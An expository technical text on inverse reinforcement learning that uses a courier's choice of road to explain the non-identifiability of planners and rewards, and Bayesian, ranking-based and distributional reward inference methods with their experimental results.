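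An attitude to risk can also be part of the planner. The courier who counts each lost minute as two, and refuses the mountain road when a crash means losing 8,000 minutes, scores that road as a risk-neutral courier would if a crash meant losing about 16,000. A cautious planner with the smaller loss and a risk-neutral planner with the larger one therefore lead to the same choices at the fork.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume the learner already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so further observation can't help. They show that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. Choosing a cautious policy doesn't protect a helper either, because whatever it does, some reward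 function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible in that environment.

A planner that ignores rewards may look like a cheat, but there is a more troubling pair. For any planner p, define its negative by

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R).$$

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If p is a fully rational planner, −p always picks the worst option. In case B, the reversed pair describes a courier who values a crash at +11,990 and takes the valley road every morning because they always choose the option they like least. A helper who accepted this description would drive the courier over the mountain in the hope of crashing.

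Observing the courier in more environments doesn't solve the problem. Barriers on the road could separate the mountain's reward from the ditch's because the learner held its model of the courier fixed. The anti-rational courier acts exactly as the rational one does, both with the barriers and in any other environment.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

The hypothesis that a courier wants crashes and always fails to get them seems needlessly complicated, so the learner could apply Occam's razor and give simpler pairs a higher prior probability. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Such a prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

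Take any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to apply p to R. In the other direction, a program for the policy becomes a program for a useless pair with another short addition. That pair consists of the planner p_π, which always outputs π, and a reward of zero everywhere. In symbols,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1, \qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2,$$

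where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the additions. Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the useless one. The same argument works for a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. On that account the courier is perfectly rational and wants nothing except to behave as they do. The reversed pair costs almost nothing extra, since it takes a program about as long to pick the lowest cost as to pick the highest reward.

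This places the useless pairs close to the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one most people would endorse, lies well above it. A sensible account of a person has to include the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. The policy alone isn't enough to distinguish bias from preference, and they cite evidence that judgements about this vary between cultures and even within one person. So the sensible pair should need information that the policy lacks. If it needs 100 extra bits, the prior odds against it are about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and no observation can change them because all the pairs predict the same actions.

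The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest description of what people do may include their real goals and ways of planning. In that case, the sensible pair is about as short as any. The learner would then face a near tie, settled by small differences in program length. Those differences depend on the programming language, and a sufficiently contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their result to languages in which the basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, are short. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed pair remains about as simple as the sensible one.

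Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the argument work. Mindermann and Armstrong consider adding running time to program length, but the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the simplest useless pairs, but splitting the states into two groups and using a different useless pair in each gives a new useless pair that meets this requirement.

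### What could break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have derived from observation alone. Even quite weak assumptions would help with the courier. If the learner assumes that people usually take the plainly faster of two safe roads, it can reject both the reversed planner and the one that ignores rewards. To reject the explanation that the courier merely wants to behave as they do, it needs an assumption about the reward, such as that it depends on minutes and crashes.

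Evidence about how a person reasons might also help distinguish between explanations of her actions. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. If we could inspect her reasoning, we might find a procedure that estimates the odds from the cards and calls when a win is likely, or one that reads the opponent's behaviour and calls when a win is unlikely. The theorem doesn't rule out this evidence because it concerns policies, and different procedures can produce the same policy. But we would still have to know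 which part of her reasoning represents her belief about whether she will win and which part represents what she wants.

Watching the player for longer, to see how she responds to flirtation or what she does after glimpsing her opponent's cards, helps us infer what she wants only if we already assume that she is a recognisable kind of human being. Without that assumption, an agent who wants love could act in every situation exactly like one who wants money. Armstrong makes this argument in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where Alice is the poker player. He calls the general problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes that a learner extract the assumptions that people already use to interpret one another.

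Commenters on the essay replied that this only moves the problem, because a learner would also have to infer how people infer preferences, which is no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier but denied that it is hopeless. People build mental models of situations and label some outcomes as better or worse, he argued, and a learner could look for those labels. One critic found this the most promising approach to learning values, but expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods aren't good enough to find such labels and won't be soon. The approach also needs a normative assumption, because someone has to decide that these labels count as values and that a reflex, for example, doesn't. For now, a learner chooses between explanations that fit the same actions mostly by using assumptions its designers supply, so its conclusions about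 the courier are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Uncertain values and settled mixtures

Even if we knew that the demonstrator was rational and what they believed about the world, we might not be able to tell from their actions whether they are unsure what matters or sure that several things matter. A thought experiment from an online forum on AI alignment illustrates this with two people, Alice (not the earlier poker player) and Bob. Alice believes that one of two utility functions is the right one but doesn't know which. Bob is sure of his utility function, which is a weighted sum of the same two, with weights that happen to equal the probabilities Alice assigns them.

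Suppose Alice and Bob are both couriers, and the mountain road is safe but driving on it disturbs nesting birds. Under U₁, only minutes matter, so the road is worth 10. Under U₂, disturbing the birds is as bad as losing 40 minutes, so the road is worth −30. Alice is 70% confident in U₁ and 30% confident in U₂, while Bob values both, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Mountain road | Valley road | Better road |
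|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, only minutes count | 10 | 0 | Mountain |
| U₂, the birds count too | −30 | 0 | Valley |
| Alice's expected utility, 0.7 × U₁ + 0.3 × U₂ | −2 | 0 | Valley |
| Bob's utility, 0.7 × U₁ + 0.3 × U₂ | −2 | 0 | Valley |
| Alice, once she learns that U₁ is right | 10 | 0 | Mountain |
| Alice, once she learns that U₂ is right | −30 | 0 | Valley |
| Bob, after hearing the same argument | −2 | 0 | Valley |

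Both take the valley road. Offering them gambles wouldn't separate them, because for any action a

$$0.7\,\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid a] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[U_2 \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[\,0.7\,U_1 + 0.3\,U_2 \mid a\,].$$

The left side is Alice's expected utility and the right side is Bob's. If both make Boltzmann errors with the same beta, they also make those errors equally often.

Suppose a helper finds a conclusive moral argument for U₁. Alice wants to act on whichever utility function is right, so the helper should take the mountain road for her. Treating her like Bob would add 10 minutes to each of her trips. Bob's concern for the birds doesn't depend on which utility function is right, so the helper should keep to the valley for him. This difference arises only because the argument is a moral one, since news that the birds had left the mountain would change the best road for both of them.

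Several readers of the thought experiment denied that Alice and Bob would really act alike, because only Alice has a reason to investigate. If she could learn the answer before a single trip, she would take the mountain with probability 0.7 and gain 10 minutes, so the answer is worth up to 7 minutes to her and nothing to Bob. One reader wrote that a rational Alice should be reading philosophy papers. Another pointed out that a learner could use other behaviour, since anything that shows how Alice thinks is some evidence about how she would respond to a moral argument. With a good enough model of people, even watching her eat breakfast would help a little. A learner who can talk to Alice could also give her the argument and see what she does.

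The author answered that the case rules these opportunities out. Alice's information stays the same while the learner observes her, and she can't get more, perhaps because nobody around her knows the answer. Her actions then can't depend on whether she would find an answer useful. The author granted that real cases may not be entirely like this, but thought the problem would still arise if they were like this for one part of what a person values. The author was confused about the idea of predicting Alice's response from unrelated behaviour, but didn't claim it was wrong. Another participant doubted that data could replace a good prior about human beings, much of which people have from the structure of their brains. Still, the replies show that this problem is much less severe than the one about planners. Alice and Bob have different policies once we count what they have heard as part of the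 state, so the right observations can tell them apart if we assume they are rational.

The difference becomes observable when Alice receives moral information that changes how she ranks her options, or when she can buy such information for less than it is worth to her. In the courier's case, the mountain road beats the valley only if her confidence in U₁ exceeds 75%, since 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. If she always takes the better road, an argument that raises her confidence from 70% to 72% doesn't change her choice, and neither does proof that U₂ is right, because she was already taking the valley road. If she instead makes Boltzmann errors with beta at 1, the rise to 72% increases her share of mountain trips from 12% to 23%, which a learner could detect over many mornings. The learner might infer that the birds had left, though, unless it also knew that she had heard a moral argument.

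## Inferring a probability distribution over reward functions

Several reward functions will usually fit the same mornings, even if the learner has the right model of how the courier plans. Ng and Russell's method picks one of them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed keeping them all and giving each a posterior probability.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator isn't exploring and follows the same policy throughout. The choices are then independent once the reward is fixed, so the learner can multiply the prior by the Boltzmann probability of each choice:

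$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a')}}.$$

Here Q\*ᵣ is the optimal Q-value if r is the true reward. For the prior, they suggest a uniform distribution if the learner knows nothing, or a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, if most states probably have negligible rewards. They also prove that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Their penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are near zero. In the earlier example, this penalty led their method to explain the courier's refusal as a dislike of arriving over the mountain.

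### One update by hand

Suppose the learner knows that 1 in 1,000 mountain trips ends in the ditch, sets the reward for the valley road to 0, and considers three reward functions. "Rough road" gives −2 for the mountain road and 0 for the ditch. "Bad crash" gives 10 for the mountain road and −12,000 for the ditch, and "mild crash" gives 10 and −6,000. Beta is 0.1. The learner observes the courier on two mornings, and the courier takes the valley road both times.

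| Candidate | Prior | Q\* of the mountain road | Chance of choosing the valley | Prior × chance² | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough road | 0.50 | −2 | 0.550 | 0.151 | 0.57 |
| Bad crash | 0.25 | −2 | 0.550 | 0.076 | 0.28 |
| Mild crash | 0.25 | 4 | 0.401 | 0.040 | 0.15 |

The last column shows each product divided by the total of the products, 0.267. After two mornings, the probability of a mild crash falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The rough road is still twice as probable as the bad crash, because both give the mountain road the same Q-value.

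The denominator of the Boltzmann rule changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant when they compute the posterior. In this example, that would leave the posterior equal to the prior, because the valley road is worth 0 under all three candidates. Bajgar and colleagues write the denominator out in full, as the table does.

### A planning problem in every sample

A learner can't list every candidate if 100 junctions each have their own reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

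1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible values and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values under the proposal, and from them its prior times its likelihood.
4. Move to the proposal if this product is higher than the current one. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
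5. Repeat from step 2, and use the reward functions visited as samples.

The walk needs only ratios, so the learner never has to add up the products for all possible rewards. The learner would accept a proposed move from the rough road to the mild crash about one time in four (0.040/0.151) and would always accept the reverse move.

Step 3 takes the most computation. Q\* assumes that the courier acts optimally after the present choice, so the learner has to find the best continuation from every place that choice might lead. This takes one line of arithmetic at the fork, but in a city, a higher reward on one street can change the best route from many others. PolicyWalk saves some work by checking whether the old optimal policy is still optimal and, if it isn't, updating it instead of starting again. But this still requires an environment that the learner can solve quickly, thousands of times.

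### Working backwards from Q-values

It is much easier to compute rewards from Q-values than the reverse. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which runs MCMC mainly over Q-values and recovers the rewards by subtraction. For example, if a safe mountain road with two legs has a Q-value of −2 at the fork and −1 at the pass, and γ is 1, the first leg has a reward of −2 − (−1) = −1. Each MCMC step takes less computation, but the method still needs many steps and scales poorly to large problems.

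*Variational inference* replaces the random walk with an optimisation. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions q, such as Gaussians with adjustable means and variances, and looks for the member that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid r)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is higher when rewards drawn from q explain the demonstrations well. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) applies this approach to records from intensive care, where experimenting with treatments would be unethical. One neural network outputs a mean and variance for each reward, another outputs Q-values, and a constraint keeps the two roughly consistent. In the inferred reward, ventilating an otherwise average patient became more valuable as blood oxygen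 fell below average. Because the clinicians' true reward is unknown, the records can't be used to check whether the inferred uncertainty is the right size.

One reason to doubt AVRIL is that it learns a single set of Q-values, while a distribution over rewards should come with a distribution over Q-values. QVIRL (Bajgar et al., 2026) instead learns a joint distribution over Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the distribution over rewards from it. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL in 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. In each one, a simulated Boltzmann demonstrator with a beta of 2 provided five demonstrations of five steps. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference for the true posterior.

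A good 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it for 88.8% of states, QVIRL's for 90.1%, and AVRIL's for only 52.1%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL. These figures show how well each method approximates the posterior when the assumed model of the demonstrator is correct, but don't establish that the intervals would be reliable for people, who may not follow the Boltzmann rule. QVIRL also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done, but there is no reference posterior for those games.

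Another way to avoid planning is to estimate the likelihood from data. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has records of demonstrators whose rewards it already knows. A dispatcher might have records of couriers working under several known bonus schemes. To judge how probable a choice is under a candidate reward r, the learner checks how often demonstrators with similar rewards made similar choices in similar situations:

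$$\hat p(s,a \mid r) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(r,r_j)}{\sum_j K'(r,r_j)}.$$

The kernels K and K′ are weights that shrink with distance. In a simulated sepsis ward with 46 measurements per patient, Mandyam and colleagues used records of choices made under four known rewards to infer a fifth. With fewer than 1,000 observed choices under the fifth reward, policies based on their posterior lost less than policies based on AVRIL's. The method works less well when the reward has many separate parts. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with 25 unknown rewards, it found the corner with the highest reward but inferred the wrong rewards for some other squares.

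### Ranked demonstrations

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by using a different kind of evidence. In their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), someone compares pairs of demonstrations and states which is better. If r(τ) is the total reward along a demonstration τ, the probability of preferring τ₂ to τ₁ is

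$$P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_2)}}{e^{\beta r(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta r(\tau_2)}}.$$

The learner only has to add up rewards along past events. To make this even faster, Brown and colleagues first train a neural network to summarise each game screen as 64 features, then treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. They total the features of each demonstration once, so evaluating each new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. They drew 100,000 samples for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. They say a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

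Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games with the score hidden. For each game, they gave the learner 12 mediocre demonstrations and the correct ranking of every pair. They then trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy from the mean reward | Policy from the most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
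| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game. But the rankings came from the true scores, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles mistaken judgements. Rankings also aren't always the better evidence. In small gridworlds with more than five optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which had to generate its own rankings by treating random behaviour as worse.

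Rankings can help distinguish between reward functions that predict the same choices. Suppose the courier ranks a crash-free mountain trip above a valley trip. With beta at 0.1, the probability of this ranking is 45% if the mountain road is rough (a return of −2, against 0 for the valley) and 73% if the danger is a bad crash (10 against 0). One such ranking lowers the odds in favour of the rough road from 2:1 to about 1.2:1. This works only if the courier judges how the trip turned out. If the courier marks the trip down because it could have ended in a crash, the ranking reflects the decision rather than the outcome, and the formula will interpret it incorrectly.

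### What the posterior is uncertain about

With choices alone, more data removes only some of the uncertainty. Suppose the learner watches for 100 mornings, and the courier takes the valley road on 55 of them, as expected if the mountain road is worth −2. Starting from the original prior, the probability of a mild crash falls below half a percent. The rough road remains exactly twice as probable as the bad crash, however many mornings the learner watches.

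Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as both the known-reward records and the new demonstrations grow without limit, their method's posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof assumes that the prior and the records cover the possibilities well enough. The prior still determines how probability is divided among those rewards.

The remaining spread reflects the learner's uncertainty about a fixed reward function, not variation in the reward from trip to trip. Boltzmann choices still reveal only average rewards. If the learner treats each trip's result as a random reward, as Wu and colleagues do, observing enough mornings will narrow the posterior for the mountain road's mean reward to very near −2. Yet one trip in a thousand may still lose 11,990 minutes. After only two mornings, the posterior would be wide even if every trip lost exactly 2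 minutes. A narrow posterior is therefore not evidence that the road is safe.

### When the mean is enough

A learner that cares only about expected return, and will learn nothing more before it acts, can discard everything in the posterior except the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove this in a few lines. For a fixed policy π and known transition probabilities, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, w(π) · r, where the weights are the discounted frequencies with which π visits each state. So

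$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\big[w(\pi)\cdot r\big] = w(\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}[r].$$

The policy with the highest average return across the posterior is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. In the worked example, the mean reward is about 3.2 for the mountain road and −4,300 for the ditch. Subtracting the expected loss from crashing gives the mountain road a value of 3.2 − 4.3 = −1.1, so the learner takes the valley road. If barriers make crashes impossible, the mountain road is worth 3.2 and the learner takes it. A learner that kept only the most probable candidate, the rough road, would still take the valley road.

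This result also justifies methods that never compute a posterior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from examples of behaviour with known rewards. This requires no explicit model of the demonstrator, and the examples can include clumsy attempts or gestures. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the prediction approaches the posterior mean reward as the amount of data grows, and the resulting policy approaches the highest expected return. The examples must come from the same kind of people and tasks as the new behaviour.

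*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the optimal policy for the mean may contradict what the demonstrator did. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.9 to a value of −2 for the mountain road and 0.1 to a value of 40. The mean is 2.2, so the learner takes the mountain road even if the courier has always taken the valley. This is a problem if the learner is meant to imitate the courier. If it is meant to maximize expected return, the mountain road is the right choice as long as the probabilities are right, though that choice depends heavily on the 0.1. Heavy-tailed priors on losses make the mean even more sensitive to unlikely candidates.

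The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that it considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, a crash has a 1 in 10 chance and a loss of 120 minutes. In the other, a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a loss of 12,000 minutes. The mountain road is worth −2 in either case. But multiplying the average probability (0.0505) by the average loss (6,060 minutes) gives an expected loss of 306 minutes and a value of −296. The learner therefore has to keep each probability paired with its loss.

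A risk-averse learner needs more than the mean reward, since its choice depends on how bad the rewards could be. A learner that can ask for more evidence also needs more than the mean to work out how much that evidence would help. In the example with barriers, finding out the true reward first would save 2 minutes a trip if the road is rough, which has a probability of 0.57, so the expected saving is about 1.1 minutes a trip. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request, and bounds the expected number needed before the learner's policy is very likely to be close to optimal. The quality of the posterior affects how much a learner gains from these requests. When Bajgar and colleagues let learners request up to 30 demonstrations in gridworlds, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped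 improving after about 10.

The rest of the posterior can also show that the mean is badly wrong. Brown and colleagues evaluated a Beam Rider policy that does nothing, which keeps the game running until the emulator times out. Its true score was 0, but its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best policy. A low percentile can also result from good play that is unlike the demonstrations. In Breakout, a policy that scored 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370, probably because no demonstration had scored above 32. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from this policy and one from a policy that never released the ball, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's mean fell from 41 to −5.

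### Two couriers in one record

This inference assumes that one reward produced the data. Suppose the data include 1,000 trips by Omar, who values the mountain road at 3 minutes, and 1,000 by Petra, who values it at −3. With beta at 1, Omar takes the mountain road 95% of the time and Petra 5%, so half of all the trips go over the mountain. A learner that starts from a flat prior and fits one reward to all the trips estimates that the road is worth 0, with a posterior standard deviation of less than 0.05 minutes.

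The learner is then almost certain of a value that neither courier holds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes the result of such a fit as "an average that represents nobody". If the learner were watching only one courier and couldn't tell whether the road was worth 3 or −3 to that person, more trips would show which value was right. Here both values are correct, and more trips only make the learner surer of 0. If a dispatcher relied on that figure and sent both couriers the same way, one of them would lose 3 minutes a trip.

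If the record doesn't show which trips had the same driver, the learner can't detect the mistake, because a single indifferent courier would also take each road half the time. Linking the trips by driver, even without names, would reveal the mistake, because two trips by the same driver would use the same road 91% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent courier.

The 2026 method uses such links to sort demonstrators into groups with a shared reward, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Its prior, the Chinese restaurant process, makes a demonstrator more likely to join a large group but always leaves some chance of starting a new one. The sampler alternates between reassigning demonstrators and updating each group's reward. Each reward evaluation requires planning, so the computation grows with the number of trajectories and groups. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric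 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier grouped individual observations instead of people, so that several simple rewards could replace one complicated one. With this grouping, two clusters of trips could come from two couriers or from one courier whose goals vary by day.

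## Inferring the distribution of a random reward

A Bayesian learner may consider thousands of reward functions, but each one usually assigns a fixed reward to a given state and action. In case B, the mountain road's reward can instead be random, with +10 on most trips and −11,990 on one in a thousand. A learner can hope to recover those odds only if the demonstrator cares about more than the average reward.

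Wu and colleagues built *Distributional IRL* (DistIRL) for this problem. It works offline, meaning the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and can't act in the environment. The method treats the reward as random instead of fixed, compares whole distributions of returns instead of averages, and assumes a particular attitude to risk.

### A new reward at every step

For each state and action, the learner has a probability distribution q(r | s, a) and draws a new reward from it at every step. A neural network outputs the parameters of this distribution. One option is the *skew-normal*, a bell curve that can be asymmetric, whose parameters are a mean, a standard deviation and a skew. The return is the discounted sum of the draws, so it varies even when the courier takes the same actions in the same states.

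A skew-normal can't describe case B. Skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, lies between −1 and 1 for this family, while the mountain road's reward has a skewness of about −32. An ordinary bell curve with the right mean and standard deviation (−2 and 379) would predict that the courier loses more than six hours on about one trip in six and practically never loses 11,990 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest heavy-tailed distributions for cases where rare but significant events dominate, and their method accepts any family with a suitably differentiable formula. But the modeller has to choose the family in advance, and choices at the fork provide little information about the distribution's shape.

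### Dominance in place of a higher average

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's average return beats the learner's. DistIRL uses a stricter standard, *first-order stochastic dominance*. A random return X dominates Y if X is never more likely than Y to fall at or below any threshold z:

$$F_X(z) \le F_Y(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

where F is the cumulative probability. By a classical theorem, this is the same as saying that everyone who prefers more to less would be at least as happy with X, whatever their attitude to risk. Dominance therefore implies an average at least as high, but a higher average doesn't imply dominance.

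To measure how far the demonstrator's return Z^E falls short of dominating the learner's return Z^π, Wu and colleagues compare *quantiles*. The quantile F⁻¹(v) is the value that separates the worst fraction v of cases from the rest. Their loss is the area between the two quantile curves, counted only where the learner is ahead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \int_0^1 \big[F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v) - F^{-1}_{Z^E}(v)\big]_+\,dv,$$

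where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose each has four equally likely returns, sorted from worst to best.

| Quarter of cases | Demonstrator | Learner | Difference | Counted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −2 | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both averages are 0, so comparing means shows no difference, but the dominance loss is (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. When the averages are equal, the learner's total lead in some cases equals its total deficit in others, so the loss can be zero only if the two distributions are identical.

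But a demonstrator's choice can be optimal without dominating the alternatives. Suppose the courier takes the valley road, while the learner's current policy takes the mountain road. In case A, the mountain road is rough and the valley is 2 minutes better on every trip, so the valley dominates and the loss is 0. In case B, the mountain road carries a rare risk of a crash but is 10 minutes better on 999 trips in 1,000, so the loss is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The loss stays at 9.99 if the crash is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad, because it doesn't count outcomes where the learner does worse. Judged by this loss alone, the rough road is therefore a better explanation than the rare crash, even if the crash is the courier's real reason.

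### The prior, the critic and the policy

The loss also serves as a likelihood. Wu and colleagues treat a reward as exponentially more probable the smaller its loss, and train q to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\mathcal{L}] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

The second term keeps q close to a prior p₀, for which they use a standard normal distribution in their robot experiments. Each round of training then goes as follows:

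1. Take a batch of states and actions from the demonstrations, and for each state also draw an action from the learner's current policy.
2. Draw rewards for both sets of actions from q, and add them up into sample returns for the demonstrator and the learner.
3. Update the *critic*, a network that predicts the distribution of returns from each state and action.
4. Update the policy to favour actions whose return distributions score well on a chosen risk measure, with an entropy bonus for randomness.
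5. Update q to reduce the objective above.

The states always come from the demonstrations. If the courier never ends up in the ditch, the learner has no data on what happens there and has to treat the crash as part of the random reward of the mountain road.

The critic represents each return distribution by a list of quantiles, which it learns by *quantile regression*. This method penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% quantile, an overestimate is penalised 19 times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the estimate settles where 5% of the returns lie below it. Wu and colleagues use 200 quantiles, each covering half a percent of cases. That is too coarse for a single trip over the mountain in case B, because a crash with a probability of 0.1% fits inside the lowest band. All 200 quantiles would be at or very near +10, so the estimated average of the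 worst 5% of returns would be about +10, while the true average is −230.

The policy update uses this average of the worst 5%, which is CVaR applied to returns instead of costs. Ideally, the update would weight exactly the quantiles where dominance fails, but Wu and colleagues can't compute those weights during training, so they use a *distortion risk measure*, a weighted average of the quantiles with weights fixed in advance. One return dominates another if it scores at least as well on every such measure. Optimising a single measure is a weaker condition, and the modeller chooses which one. In effect, the policy follows a Boltzmann rule with CVaR at 5% in place of the expected return.

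### Gridworld and mice

The simplest experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with two goals on the right-hand side. The bottom goal gives a steady reward, while the top goal's reward varies from run to run with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten runs, and the agent went to the bottom goal in nine of them. DistIRL found both goals from these runs and assigned a high variance to the top one. A Bayesian IRL baseline recovered the means reasonably well, but it missed the variance and gave high rewards to part of the lower left corner, where there were none.

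A risk-neutral Boltzmann agent with beta at 1 would also choose the bottom goal nine times in ten if that goal were worth 2.2 more on average, so the nine choices alone don't establish variance. DistIRL could infer variance from the avoidance because Wu and colleagues had set it to assume risk aversion, which was correct in this case.

Wu and colleagues' second experiment has no known reward. A depth camera filmed mice exploring an arena without food or other prizes, and software divided their movements into short units such as grooming or sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next one as the action, with ten states and ten actions, and analysed 159 sequences. The data also included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. Earlier research had found that a simulated agent rewarded with the average dopamine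 signal reproduced the transitions between units, so the recordings can be used to check the inferred reward independently.

With a skew-normal reward, the average reward DistIRL inferred for each transition correlated at about 0.3 with average dopamine, the highest of the methods compared. The inferred distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than those from Bayesian IRL. Interestingly, behaviour alone contains some trace of the signal, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the averages. The measured distributions often have several peaks, which a skew-normal can't reproduce. The comparison also assumes that dopamine is close to the reward a mouse pursues. If dopamine also reflects surprise or movement, a perfect reward model wouldn't match it, and a closer match wouldn't necessarily mean a better model.

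### Simulated robots with random penalties

The robot benchmarks have known rewards. Wu and colleagues added random penalties to standard simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step on which it exceeds a speed limit. Hopper, a one-legged robot, loses 50 points with the same probability when it leans too far. They trained demonstrators with a CVaR objective, recorded ten runs for each robot and used these runs to train four offline methods. Among these, behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, while ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL are maximum-entropy methods that rely on average returns.

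| Robot | Demonstrator | DistIRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Offline ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 | 826 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 | 192 |

DistIRL nearly matches the demonstrators and needs little data. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,502 with three runs instead of ten, and 3,238 with one. Offline ML-IRL was at a disadvantage because its model of the environment came from data collected under risk-neutral rewards. On the ordinary version of HalfCheetah, which has no random penalties, Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 and DistIRL scored 7,779, but DistIRL reached 11,239 once it had the same amount of data.

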